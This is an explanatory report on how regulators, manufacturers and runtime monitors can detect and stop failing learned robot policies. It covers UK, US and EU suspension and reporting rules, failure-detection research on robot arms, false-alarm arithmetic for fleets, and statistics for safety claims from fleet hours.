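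## Give outside authorities the power to restrict or withdraw

Supporters of outside oversight want a public authority that can read the safety data and narrow, suspend or end an approval against the company's wishes. Lawmakers have gone furthest with road vehicles, but factory machines and medical devices have their own rules.

### Why a developer should not judge alone

The developer usually holds the evidence of what caused a crash. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Perren, Balcombe and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, describe how early dashcam footage gave the false impression that no software could have detected her sooner. Someone with only that video would probably have blamed her. Federal investigators later reconstructed the crash from what the car's software had perceived, and found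 that it had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but misclassified her as a vehicle and failed to predict her path.

The developer also pays for stopping its robots, while other people bear much of the harm if the robots keep running. Parking 1,000 warehouse arms might cost their manufacturer $300,000 a day. If its engineers put the chance of a serious injury at 1% a day, and an injury would cost the company $1 million, another day of operation costs it $10,000 on average. An honest manager who compares only these sums will keep the arms running. Liability law can raise what the company pays for an injury, but no payment would make a crushed hand acceptable to the packer who suffers it.

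A company may also mistake a pattern for bad luck. Suppose five robot makers buy the same policy from one supplier, each expects a certain kind of accident once in five years, and all five have one in the same year. Each company had about an 18% chance of at least one such accident that year, so its engineers can reasonably treat it as isolated. An authority that receives all five reports sees five accidents where it expected one, which would happen by chance about once in 270 years.

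Perren and colleagues want the regulator to be able to act against every manufacturer whose vehicles share a flawed driving system, much as recalls already cover a faulty brake or airbag fitted to several makes. They also warn that a company could set up a separate legal entity for each deployment, so that a penalty against one would not affect the others.

### The developers' reply

Developers answer that they can act much faster than outside authorities. A manufacturer that finds a fault in the afternoon can cap the speed of every connected arm that evening, whereas the final federal report on the Tempe crash took 20 months. Developers also know what each software version changed and which odd readings come from a dirty lens. The industry and government contacts whom Perren and colleagues consulted agreed that few people can interpret this data, and that most of those who can probably work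 for developers.

An authority with less expertise may stop a fleet after a conspicuous accident and overlook a more dangerous fault that has not yet made the news. Needless stops also create safety risks, because people have to lift boxes by hand while the robot arms are parked.

A regulator that uses mandatory reports to impose fines gives companies a reason to describe each event as narrowly as they can. The UK's aviation regulator wants people to report freely, so it promises not to prosecute inadvertent breaches that it learns of only through such reports, except in cases of gross negligence.

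The argument from speed supports letting the company stop its robots first, but not letting it alone decide when they restart. The 20 months are also a poor comparison, because an authority can suspend an approval before an investigation ends. The argument from expertise is harder to answer, because an authority that cannot check a company's analysis has little choice but to accept it or distrust everything, and legal powers alone won't give it the staff it needs.

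### The framework that TRL drew up for Britain

TRL, a British transport research organization, designed a monitoring scheme for the Department for Transport in 2022. It covers driverless electric pods and shuttles that travel at up to 20 mph on a fixed route or in a fixed area, though TRL meant it to extend to other vehicles. The scheme divides the work among the company that makes the vehicle, the company that operates it, the authority that approves it and a separate regulator that monitors it in service.

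Before release, the regulator sets the minimum data that every vehicle must record, including collisions, near misses and traffic violations. The manufacturer adds whatever data it needs to check the claims in its own safety case, such as how often the vehicle fails to detect an object. Before approval and periodically afterwards, auditors examine the manufacturer's safety management system, which is its procedures for finding and investigating problems.

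A companion report by Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022), also titled *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, explains how single events become indicators. One collision is a measure, while the number of collisions of that type per million miles is a safety performance indicator. To compare indicators fairly, analysts must remove false alarms and separate the results by weather, road type and other conditions that affect risk. The report assigns the main tasks as follows:

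| Task | Who does it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the data | Operator | Manufacturer |
| Calculate the indicators | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Set targets and thresholds | Regulator, after consulting the manufacturer | Approval authority |
| Gather comparable data on human drivers | Regulator | Regulator |
| Compare the indicators with the targets | Regulator | Regulator |
| Impose new requirements or change the approval | Regulator | Approval authority |

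This division prevents the developer from choosing thresholds that it will never breach. But the developer still calculates the figures and is the first to judge whether an event broke the terms of approval. An audit can confirm that a company has a procedure for classifying near misses without revealing that it misclassified a particular one. The scheme partly makes up for this by using police reports and public complaints, which can reveal events that the vehicle failed to detect.

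Under the proposal, the manufacturer would immediately report any injury and any event showing that an argument in the safety case no longer holds. It would also immediately report police-reported collisions that only damage property, partly so that the regulator can deal with the press. It would send other data periodically, perhaps every six months. Each event report would give the software version and state whether the vehicle was inside its operating domain, whether the safety case had listed the hazard, and whether the company had accepted the risk without doing anything to reduce it. The last two entries help distinguish a risk the approval authority knew the company was taking from a danger nobody foresaw.

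Perren, Balcombe and colleagues would base penalties more on how likely an event is to recur and how bad it could be than on how much harm it did. A near miss with an unexplained cause could therefore justify suspension, while a fatal crash with a corrected cause might not. A regulator with little information has to assume the worst, so a company that explains the event fully can expect a milder response.

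The scheme would be less useful to the public, because outsiders would see only combined totals for all manufacturers, while each manufacturer would receive its own comparison with human drivers. A council deciding whether to admit a particular shuttle could not look up that shuttle's record. Perren, Reed and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet established how well the leading indicators predict harm, so the first thresholds would be provisional.

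### What the UK Act adopted

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State, a government minister, can authorize a vehicle to drive itself in stated locations and circumstances. A named company, the authorized self-driving entity, has general responsibility for keeping each authorized vehicle safe and legal.

The minister can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorization at any time with the company's agreement. Without that agreement, the minister must be satisfied that the company has missed a requirement, that the vehicle has committed a traffic infraction, or that the vehicle is no longer safe and legal everywhere it is allowed to drive itself. If the minister only suspects one of these things, the minister can still suspend or temporarily vary the authorization while officials investigate. The company can appeal.

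A single red-light violation is therefore enough to permit withdrawal, but unlike a trigger, the power does not require the minister to act. This discretion suits cases that nobody foresaw, but a minister under pressure from industry or the newspapers could use the power too rarely or too readily.

A suspension normally takes effect when the company receives the notice, which can come by email. The notice ends the legal permission but does not stop a vehicle that is halfway across a junction, so the company must already have built a way to bring the vehicle to a safe exit state. For privately owned vehicles, the Act also requires rules that reduce the chance of people using a vehicle without knowing it is suspended.

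The Act limits the developer's control over the evidence by letting officials demand documents, summon employees for questioning and, with a warrant, search premises. Giving false safety information, or withholding required information, is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that the missing information would have warned of. Senior managers who consent to such an offense are also guilty of it.

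The minister must also publish a yearly report on how automated vehicles perform, and can require police forces and councils to report incidents. All this follows the broad outline of TRL's scheme, but the Act leaves details such as the minimum dataset, thresholds and reporting deadlines to later regulations.

Most of these powers cannot be used yet. Most provisions of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* start only on dates that the minister sets, according to an official note to the Act. The minister cannot authorize any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, so there are no authorizations to suspend yet. The consultation on a draft of that statement ran until 9 September 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The draft requires safety at least equal to that of a careful and competent human driver.

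Two parts of the Automated Vehicles Act that matter for robots in service have taken effect. Since January 2026, the offense of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving software, as Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records. Since 15 May, companies have been able to apply for permits to run automated passenger services. But Simmons & Simmons note that the section on civil sanctions for breaking a permit's terms did not take effect with the rest, so companies could apply for permits before officials could impose those sanctions.

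The gap has mattered little so far. When Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, they used ordinary private hire licenses, which require a driver who remains legally responsible. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that no operator had finished even the first stage of the new permit process in London. A national agency grants and manages the new permits, but London's transport authority has to consent. Members of the London Assembly have criticized this division of control, according to Mondaq's *Autonomous Taxis Move One Step Closer In London*.

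### Federal recalls and California permits

Under US federal law, manufacturers certify that their new vehicles meet safety standards and can sell them without prior approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects afterwards. For automated vehicles, it relies on its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. As amended in June 2025, the order requires named companies to report the most serious crashes within five days, such as those in which someone dies, goes to the hospital or is hit while walking or cycling. The companies must report minor crashes monthly if they cause more than $1,000 of damage.

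The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns of the crash, and a crash must be reported only if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The order doesn't cover near misses. It also doesn't require companies to report the miles each fleet has driven, so a company's crash count can rise just because it has more cars.

A manufacturer that determines that its vehicles have a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days. The deadline runs from the company's own decision, so a company that is slow to decide also reports later. It must fix the vehicles free of charge, and a software update can count as the fix. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall itself, but it must first give the manufacturer a chance to respond. It doesn't license robotaxi services, so it has no permit that it could quickly suspend.

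A company needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or deploy automated vehicles in the state. The DMV can suspend the permit immediately, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. A separate state commission licenses paid rides.

In April 2026, the California DMV adopted rules that let it impose a wider range of restrictions on autonomous vehicles, including limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather conditions (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). An authority that can only suspend a permit must either remove every car or leave them all in service. The DMV could now keep a fleet off wet roads while engineers investigate a fault that appears in rain.

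The rules also require companies to report miles driven, system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. These reports give the state early warning signs and a way to calculate rates, both of which the federal order lacks. Since July, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see an automated vehicle break a traffic rule. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

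Local emergency officials have the fastest power. They can close an area electronically, for example around a fire, and the company must direct its vehicles to leave within two minutes. Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. The officials decide where the cars may not go, and the company, which understands the vehicles, gets them out. This arrangement partly answers the developers' argument about speed, but it works only if the company has built and tested the electronic connection beforehand.

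Before issuing a permit, the California DMV now asks for a safety case, which outside experts may help it review. Its *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires the manufacturer to certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside their operating domain, and to describe what they will do if conditions change during a trip, such as pulling out of the traffic lanes. Light vehicles need 50,000 test miles at each phase. A car that completes 50,000 miles without a crash could still have a true crash rate as high as one crash in about 17,000 miles, at 95% confidence, so the test alone cannot justify approval and the DMV has to rely mostly on the safety case and later reports.

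Under one rule, a manufacturer must not let a privately owned vehicle drive itself on public roads if the vehicle hasn't installed an available safety or map update. These cars therefore cannot keep driving themselves on an older version that passed its tests once the manufacturer has released a validated replacement.

None of this applies to the warehouse arm. In the United States, no federal agency approves such machines before use. The employer must report a death to the workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24. The arm's manufacturer has no equivalent duty to OSHA, so several sites could report similar injuries without anyone tracing them to the same policy update.

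### EU rules for machines and AI

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and would cover the arm. Under the regulation, control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and the machine must be correctable at all times. If a machine-learning system of this kind performs a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping the arm, an independent assessor must examine it before sale.

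A policy that keeps learning at the packing bench clearly counts as self-evolving, but it is less clear whether the term covers a network whose weights stay fixed until the manufacturer replaces them. A separate certified stop has legal as well as technical advantages, because the manufacturer can argue that its picking policy performs no safety function and so avoid the independent examination.

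The regulation requires machines to log interventions and new versions of safety software, and to keep each entry for five years after the upload. They must also keep data on safety-related decisions made by software-based safety systems for one year. Officials can ask for both sets of records to check that the machine complies. But the version log covers safety software, so it may not include a new picking policy that swings the arm over the walkway more often. A warehouse operator who wants a record of every policy version can ask for it in the contract.

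A manufacturer that has reason to think its machine is dangerous must inform national authorities immediately and correct, withdraw or recall it. The authorities can order the same steps if the manufacturer doesn't take them.

The EU's AI Act sets out monitoring duties in more detail. For AI systems that it classes as high-risk, Article 72 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its use. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause, so a provider that rolls back a robot's software after an accident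 should take care to preserve the faulty version and its logs.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The user must suspend a system that appears dangerous and tell the provider and the authorities.

These duties will apply later than lawmakers first planned, and not to all robots. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. Under the deal that Parliament and the member states announced in May 2026, the AI Act also no longer applies directly to machinery, so that manufacturers don't face two overlapping sets of rules. The European Commission can instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Until it does, a manufacturer of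 warehouse robot arms must act on known dangers but has no detailed AI Act duty to look for them.

Surgical robots are still subject to both the AI Act and medical device law. To avoid duplication, injuries are reported through the medical device system, and the AI Act's incident reports cover only breaches of fundamental rights.

### Approving changes in advance

An authority that reviews every new version of a policy will either delay useful corrections or approve them without much thought. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an alternative for medical devices, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

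In its guidance, the FDA asks for a change plan with three parts. The first lists the planned changes precisely enough for a reviewer to judge them. The second is a protocol for making each change, including where the data comes from, how engineers retrain the model, which tests it must pass and how the update reaches users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The device must keep its intended use, and a change outside the plan usually needs a new application.

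An equivalent plan for the warehouse arm might allow retraining on new packaging with the same gripper, speed and force limits, but it would not cover a heavier gripper. The plan would have to fix the number of trials and the minimum results beforehand. An authority would then have examined the manufacturer's internal promotion gate, and the company couldn't lower the pass mark when a promising version fell just short.

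If an update fails its tests, the manufacturer should not release it. The plan should explain how the manufacturer will monitor performance in real use after an update. The law allows the FDA to require notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. For a robot, the plan should name the version to restore and the person who decides whether to restore it.

The value of such a plan depends largely on how well its tests match real use. A plan that requires 30 trials will miss the same small losses as any other 30-trial gate, and the changes that cause them will have official permission. The EU AI Act has a similar provision, under which changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification and so do not require a new assessment.

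Most devices with such plans analyze images or signals and do not move anything. The nearest robotic example appears to be Maestro, a surgical robot whose maker, Moon Surgical, announced FDA clearance of a plan in 2025. Maestro holds the camera while a surgeon performs keyhole surgery, and one of its functions uses machine learning to follow the surgeon's instruments. No surgical robot that cuts or stitches under a learned policy is publicly known to have used such a plan, so there is no record yet of how one would perform after a failed update during an operation.

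### Who reports, and who can order a stop

| Rules | Who must report, and how soon | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|
| US federal vehicle law | Companies named in NHTSA's order: serious crashes in 5 days, minor ones monthly. Manufacturers: known defects in 5 working days | NHTSA, by ordering a recall after an investigation |
| California vehicle permits | Manufacturers: response to a police notice in 72 hours, plus regular data reports | The DMV, by restricting or suspending a permit. Emergency officials can clear an area in 2 minutes |
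| UK Automated Vehicles Act (no vehicles authorized yet) | The authorized company, to deadlines that regulations will set | The Secretary of State, on suspicion if necessary |
| US workplace law | Employers: a death in 8 hours, a hospital admission in 24 | A federal court, at OSHA's request, if the danger is imminent |
| EU Machinery Regulation (from January 2027) | Manufacturers: immediately, if a machine is dangerous | National market surveillance authorities |
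| EU AI Act (from August 2028 for AI in regulated products) | Providers: serious incidents in 15 days, a death in 10 | National market surveillance authorities |
| US medical device law | Manufacturers: deaths and serious injuries in 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed | The FDA, by ordering an end to distribution and use |

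## Can a monitor notice a failing policy in time?

A public authority may take a day to suspend a fleet, and a manufacturer may review its safety indicators once a week, but a policy can fail within a second. A runtime monitor watches the policy during each task, so it works on that shorter timescale, and it would be useful under all four views. It could catch failures that don't trip an independent stop, such as dropped bottles, and quickly show engineers when a version that passed its promotion gate does worse in the warehouse. It could also supply leading indicators for a safety case and warn authorities before injury reports arrive. So far, the evidence on whether monitors work comes from simulators and laboratory robots, not from working fleets.

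### Five signals of failure

A learned policy typically plans a short stretch of movement, carries out the first part, and then plans again from new camera images. A monitor can examine the plans, the images, the robot's progress or the activity inside the neural network.

| Signal | What the software measures | What it could catch at the packing bench | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent plans | How far successive plans differ over the moments that both cover | An arm that wavers between two bottles | An arm that moves steadily to the wrong bottle |
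| Lack of progress | The verdict of a vision-language model, which answers questions about video | An arm that hovers over the tote | A brief slip |
| Distance from training data | How unlike the training images the current ones are | Glare from new shrink wrap | A failure with familiar items |
| Internal features | Activity in the policy's network that resembles earlier failures | A missed grasp | Failures unlike any in the recordings |
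| Predicted future | How badly the software expects the rest of the task to go | A grasp from a poor angle | Anything its predictions leave out |

Sirius-Fleet (Huihan Liu and others, 2024) combined two of these signals. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as using one model to predict the features of future camera images and a classifier trained on earlier failures to evaluate those predictions. A separate check measured how far each new image was from the training data.

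Later researchers have tried to simplify both parts. Xu and colleagues, mostly at the Toyota Research Institute, use only successful runs, so nobody has to collect failures first. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reads the policy's internal features and needs no separate model to predict the future. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) still predicts the future, but as one safety score instead of a set of image features. When Xu and colleagues retested Sirius-Fleet's distance check, it came first in none of the 16 simulated comparisons and one of the 12 on real robots. They did not test its failure classifier, which needs recordings of failures.

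### Setting a threshold from successful runs

Most of these signals are numbers, so a team has to choose the threshold above which the alarm goes off. Conformal calibration sets this threshold using data from successful runs, so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate.

Suppose the warehouse arm completes 19 successful runs, and the team records the highest score in each. The three largest of these scores are 0.61, 0.66 and 0.74. The team will accept a false alarm in at most 10% of successful runs.

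1. Add one to the number of runs, which gives 20.
2. Multiply by 90%, the share of successful runs that should pass without an alarm. This gives 18.
3. Count up to the 18th score from the bottom, which is 0.66, and raise an alarm whenever a score exceeds it.

If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions in a ranking with the other 19. Only two of those positions are above 0.66, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%.

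To lower the limit to 5%, the team would have to use the highest score, 0.74. Lowering it to 1% would take at least 99 successful runs. The limit applies to the average over all the sets of 19 runs the team might have collected, and for about one in twelve of those sets the true rate would exceed 20%.

The method does not guarantee that a monitor will catch failures, since one that produced random scores would also stay within the 10% limit. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia's Stanford dissertation (2026), notes that guaranteeing detection would also require data from failed runs.

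Some scores naturally rise at certain moments, such as when the gripper closes. Xu and colleagues therefore let the threshold vary during the task. They use some of the successful runs to calculate the average score at each moment, and the rest to find how far above that average a successful run's score may go. Gu and colleagues set their thresholds the same way.

### Erratic robots and stalled robots

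Agia divides failures into two kinds and gives each its own detector. The first checks for erratic movement by comparing successive plans. A policy may have several good ways to do a task, so two single plans can differ by chance. The detector therefore samples a batch of plans at each step, compares it with the previous batch, and adds up the differences over the run.

The second detector looks for robots that move consistently but make no progress on the task. It uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is failing, based on the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. When the model received only a single image instead of the video, it flagged every successful run of a box-closing task as a failure.

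Agia tested the detectors on three simulated tasks (pushing a block, closing a box and covering an object) and on a real mobile robot that pushed a chair. To provoke failures, he gave objects sizes or positions outside the range the policies had seen in training. In the table, the first figure is the share of failed runs that set off an alarm, and the second is the share of successful runs that did.

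| Task | Comparing plans | Vision-language model | Alarm from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, erratic failures | 99%, 6% | 77%, 9% | 100%, 13% |
| Pushing a real chair | 80%, 10% | 90%, 0% | 100%, 10% |

In another simulated test, where robots mostly stalled or strayed, comparing plans caught only 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, but also raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The two detectors seem to catch different failures. But the chair test had only ten failed and ten successful runs. Catching all ten failures is compatible with a true detection rate of 69%, and one false alarm in ten successful runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 45%.

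The plan comparison performed worse when Xu and colleagues reproduced it on other simulated tasks, without the vision-language model. It had the best accuracy in four of 16 comparisons, but in nearly all cases it raised the alarm after a successful run would have finished. Sampling and comparing 256 plans also took 1.45 seconds per step, which was too slow for their real robots.

Other ways of measuring disagreement did worse. Ahmed and Begum trained five copies of a policy and used the differences between their actions as a warning sign, but this worked barely better than guessing. When the policy failed, the copies tended to choose the same wrong action.

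### Unfamiliar conditions and familiar failures

A policy can succeed even when the camera image shows something new. In Agia's box-closing test, the policy succeeded in 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Three detectors that compared camera images with those from earlier successful runs flagged all of these successes.

Xu and colleagues tried several more refined measures, most of them trained on successful demonstrations. They tested them on four simulated tasks, sometimes raising a camera by 10 cm partway through, and on a two-armed robot that folded a towel or wiped up a spill. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing scores 50%. The best measure in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. A warehouse operator should expect somewhat lower accuracy, because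 they have to choose one measure in advance.

A monitor trained on recorded failures can learn to distinguish harmless novelty from failure. Gu and colleagues ran policies on several tasks, marked each run as a success or failure, and trained a small network to tell the two apart using the policy's internal features. The network adds less than a millisecond per step. They tested it on tasks absent from its training data.

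The main measure is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one. On unseen simulated tasks, the researchers' monitor averaged 78%, against 74% for the best alternative. On a real arm, with 13 tasks and 60 runs of each, no method exceeded 64% on unseen tasks. Guessing would give 50%, so this is a weak basis for stopping a robot. The researchers suspect that failures on the more varied real tasks had less in common.

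Mahato and Ren (2026) report a much higher figure for a similar signal in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*. They covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut a policy's success rate in simulation from 57% to 17%. Within the failed runs, their monitor had a 97.2% chance of scoring a step shortly before the failure higher than a much earlier step. When they shifted the image instead, without retraining the monitor, this chance fell to 68.9%.

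Mahato and Ren trained and tested the monitor on the same tasks with the same starting positions, so the 97.2% doesn't show that it can predict failures in new runs. As they acknowledge, it may have learned to recognize a familiar layout or a late stage of the task. Gu and colleagues had a related problem because one of their simulators ended successful runs early and let failed ones continue to the time limit. A detector that measured only elapsed time would have seemed perfect, so they compared runs of equal length.

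### When the limit on false alarms fails

The 10% limit on false alarms in the example holds only if new runs resemble the 19 that set the threshold. Suppose a supplier switches to glossy wrapping and the arm still packs every item. Its scores may still rise on every pick, and the false alarm rate could climb far above 10%.

Xu and colleagues saw this on their real robot. When they crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it, or changed the towel's color, a monitor with thresholds set under normal conditions sometimes flagged most runs, including successful ones. Many of those successes were slow or jerky, so the researchers suggest some may have deserved an alarm. Thresholds set from successful runs under the new conditions worked better, but a warehouse would have to collect those runs while its monitor was unreliable.

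Gu and colleagues' monitor also raised more false alarms on unseen tasks than its limit allowed, in three of their five sets of tests. Agia's plan comparison was steadier. He set the threshold for about 5% false alarms, and the rate with unfamiliar boxes was 7%.

The limit can also fail because the steps within a run depend on one another. Images taken a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so 20 runs of 300 steps provide 20 independent examples, not 6,000. A team that treats every step as a separate example will be far too confident in its limit.

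A threshold set from the scores of individual steps also controls the false alarm rate per step, when the team needs the rate per run. If the threshold allows false alarms at 1% of steps and a run has 300 steps, 95% of successful runs would contain a false alarm if the steps were independent. If the false alarms were all concentrated in a few bad runs, the share could be as low as 1%. The team therefore can't work out the rate per run from the rate per step. Taking the highest score from each run, as in the example, avoids this problem, but the runs must still be independent of one another, and nineteen picks in a row from one tote may not be.

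Mahato and Ren set the alarm threshold so that 95% of individual steps under normal conditions scored below it. On the same runs used to set the threshold, their best monitor raised an average of 3.32 alarms per run. Some of these alarms may have been justified, since only 57% of runs succeed under normal conditions. Even so, an arm that stopped at every alarm would be of little use, because it would stop about three times per task.

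### What a 1% false alarm rate means for a fleet

Suppose a fleet attempts 200,000 tasks a day and fails at 0.5% of them. Its monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of successful attempts.

| | Attempts | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 1,000 | 900 |
| Successful | 199,000 | 1,990 |
| Total | 200,000 | 2,890 |

Only 900 of the 2,890 alarms (about 31%) are real, and the monitor misses another 100 failures. At 500 picks an hour, 25 warehouse arms would make 200,000 attempts in a 16-hour day, and each arm would stop for an alarm about once every eight minutes. If a remote operator spent 30 seconds on each alarm, the fleet would need 24 hours of operator time daily, and each arm would spend almost an hour a day waiting.

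This problem is hard to see in laboratory tests because failures are common in them. In the chair test, Agia's combined monitor raised 11 alarms, 10 of them real. With the same detection and false alarm rates, the fleet would have 1,000 real alarms and 19,900 false ones, so about one alarm in 21 would be real.

For 90% of the fleet's alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05%. Conformal calibration would need at least 1,999 successful runs to support that rate. A busy fleet can collect that many in hours, but the runs must also represent the conditions the fleet will face later. Raising an alarm only when two detectors agree would also reduce false alarms, but it would miss failures that only one of them can detect, such as many of Agia's stalled robots.

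How much a false alarm matters depends on what it triggers. If the arm only pauses for a second, takes a new image and tries again, 80 false alarms a day may be acceptable. But if a packer has to walk over and restart the arm each time, she will soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

### Pausing one robot or a whole version

One alarm is enough reason to pause one arm, because a short pause disrupts little work, but it is far too little evidence for pausing a version of the policy on every arm. With nearly 3,000 alarms on an ordinary day, pausing the version after any single alarm would keep the fleet permanently out of service. To decide whether to pause a version, the team has to look at how the alarms are distributed.

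| Pattern | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A single alarm | A difficult item or a false alarm | The arm pauses in its exit state, then tries again or calls for help |
| Repeated alarms on one arm | Wear or a loose camera | Take that arm out of service and inspect it |
| More alarms on arms with the new version than on similar arms with the old one | A bad update | Pause the new version everywhere |
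| More alarms on all arms at one site | New packaging or lighting | Restrict the arms to familiar items and check whether the alarms are real |

Suppose five of the 25 arms run a new version. In an eight-hour shift, they make 20,000 attempts and would normally raise about 289 alarms. If the new version fails twice as often as the old one, at 1% of attempts, they would raise about 378. A rule that pauses the new version after 340 alarms in a shift would catch this change about 97% of the time. It would pause a version that fails no more often than the old one less than once in 500 shifts.

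So a monitor that is wrong about two alarms in three can still detect a bad version within a day, because false alarms occur at a fairly steady rate. The calculation assumes that alarms are independent, but real ones will cluster, for example when low sun shines on the bench. The team should therefore base the rule on the variation it sees between ordinary shifts.

This kind of counting suits frequent, minor failures. A single contact above the force limit still needs its own immediate trigger.

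### How much warning the monitors give

Even an accurate alarm may come too late. The studies measure time in different ways, and most don't report how long before a failure the alarm sounded.

| Study | What the timing results show |
|---|---|
| Agia | In the chair test, alarms came 9.6 seconds after the start on average. The monitor detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them |
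| Xu and colleagues | Most measures raised the alarm before a successful run would have finished. In the examples shown, alarms often coincided with a visible event, such as an object slipping from the gripper |
| Gu and colleagues | Some alarms may have come before the moment at which a person judged that the robot had failed. The lead is not given in seconds |
| Ahmed and Begum | Alarms came 8.2 control steps, or 410 milliseconds, ahead |
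| Mahato and Ren | No usable warning time, because nobody checked the automatic labels for when each failure happened |

A person usually can't respond within 410 milliseconds, because noticing an unexpected alarm and pressing a button tends to take more than a second. A remote operator also has to work out what the video shows. Automatic braking might be fast enough. The warehouse arm needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop from 1 m/s, which leaves 10 milliseconds to spare. But the reported lead of 8.2 steps must be an average, so some warnings will be shorter. Images also take time to process, and the monitor updates its view of the scene only ten times a second. Even if the arm could brake in time, it couldn't put a bottle back in the tote first, and a humanoid wouldn't have time to kneel.

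Ahmed and Begum's monitor estimates the lowest safety score the robot will reach during the rest of the task. The score depends on whether the object is in view, whether it looks familiar and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. They trained the monitor on about 500 runs per task, roughly 40% of which failed, in a simulator built from photographs of the real bench. When the estimate falls below zero, software adjusts the next movement in small steps until the estimate is positive again. The adjustment takes about 3 milliseconds.

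In one task the robot had to pick up a piece of candy, and in the other it also had to put the candy in a bowl. The researchers first moved the objects by up to 5 cm and turned them by up to 30 degrees. The robot succeeded in 20% to 25% of real-world runs without the monitor and in all 50 runs of each task with it. The paper's figures contain an error, because the paper reports one of the success rates without the monitor as 25% of 50 runs, which would be 12.5 runs.

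The paper also reports a false alarm rate of 1.58% per step. A successful run lasts about 80 steps, so it would average roughly one false alarm. That is tolerable here because an alarm leads only to a small correction, but a warehouse that stopped the arm at every alarm would get little work done.

The alarm and the correction depend on the same learned estimate, so if the estimate is wrong, the monitor may fail to raise an alarm or may steer the arm toward failure. In a Simplex arrangement, by contrast, engineers verify the fallback separately. Ahmed and Begum report that the estimate becomes unreliable when objects move further than they did in training. In 8% of real grasp failures, their simulator had predicted success.

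Many failures don't need such a fast response. An arm that hovers over a tote does little harm for several seconds. Agia could therefore accept an average wait of 14 seconds for the vision-language model GPT-4o to respond. Newer models may shorten that wait. An alarm just after a bottle slips is too late to save the bottle, but it can stop the arm from closing an empty box or dropping the next item the same way.

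All five studies count failed tasks, such as a missed grasp or an unfolded towel, but none measures whether the robot came close to hurting anyone. A monitor trained to recognize failed picks would probably not raise an alarm if the arm completed a pick while its elbow swung into a packer.

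## How far fleet telemetry can change the evidence behind approval

A manufacturer has to count harmful contacts across its whole fleet to find out how often its arms hurt people, because no test before release lasts long enough. Suppose the warehouse arm's safety case claims at most one harmful contact (one above the force limit) per 10,000 hours of operation. Engineers ran test arms for 3,000 hours before release and recorded no harmful contacts.

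### What 3,000 clean hours can support

If contacts happen independently and at a steady rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−r × T). To make a statement at 95% confidence, engineers rule out every rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

e^(−r × T) = 0.05, so r × T = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3 ÷ T

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With T = 3,000 hours, r is one contact per 1,000 hours, ten times the rate claimed in the safety case. The claim may still be true, but it rests mostly on other evidence, such as the analysis of the light curtain and the force limit. Supporting it by testing alone would have taken 30,000 hours without a contact.

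The manufacturer then releases 200 arms that each work 100 hours a week, or 20,000 hours a week in total. The fleet passes 30,000 hours in the second week, but it will probably have had a contact by then. If the true rate equals the claimed one, the fleet will average two contacts a week. Each contact raises the number of hours needed to support the claim.

| Harmful contacts so far | Hours needed to support one per 10,000 at 95% confidence |
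|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |
| 10 | 170,000 |

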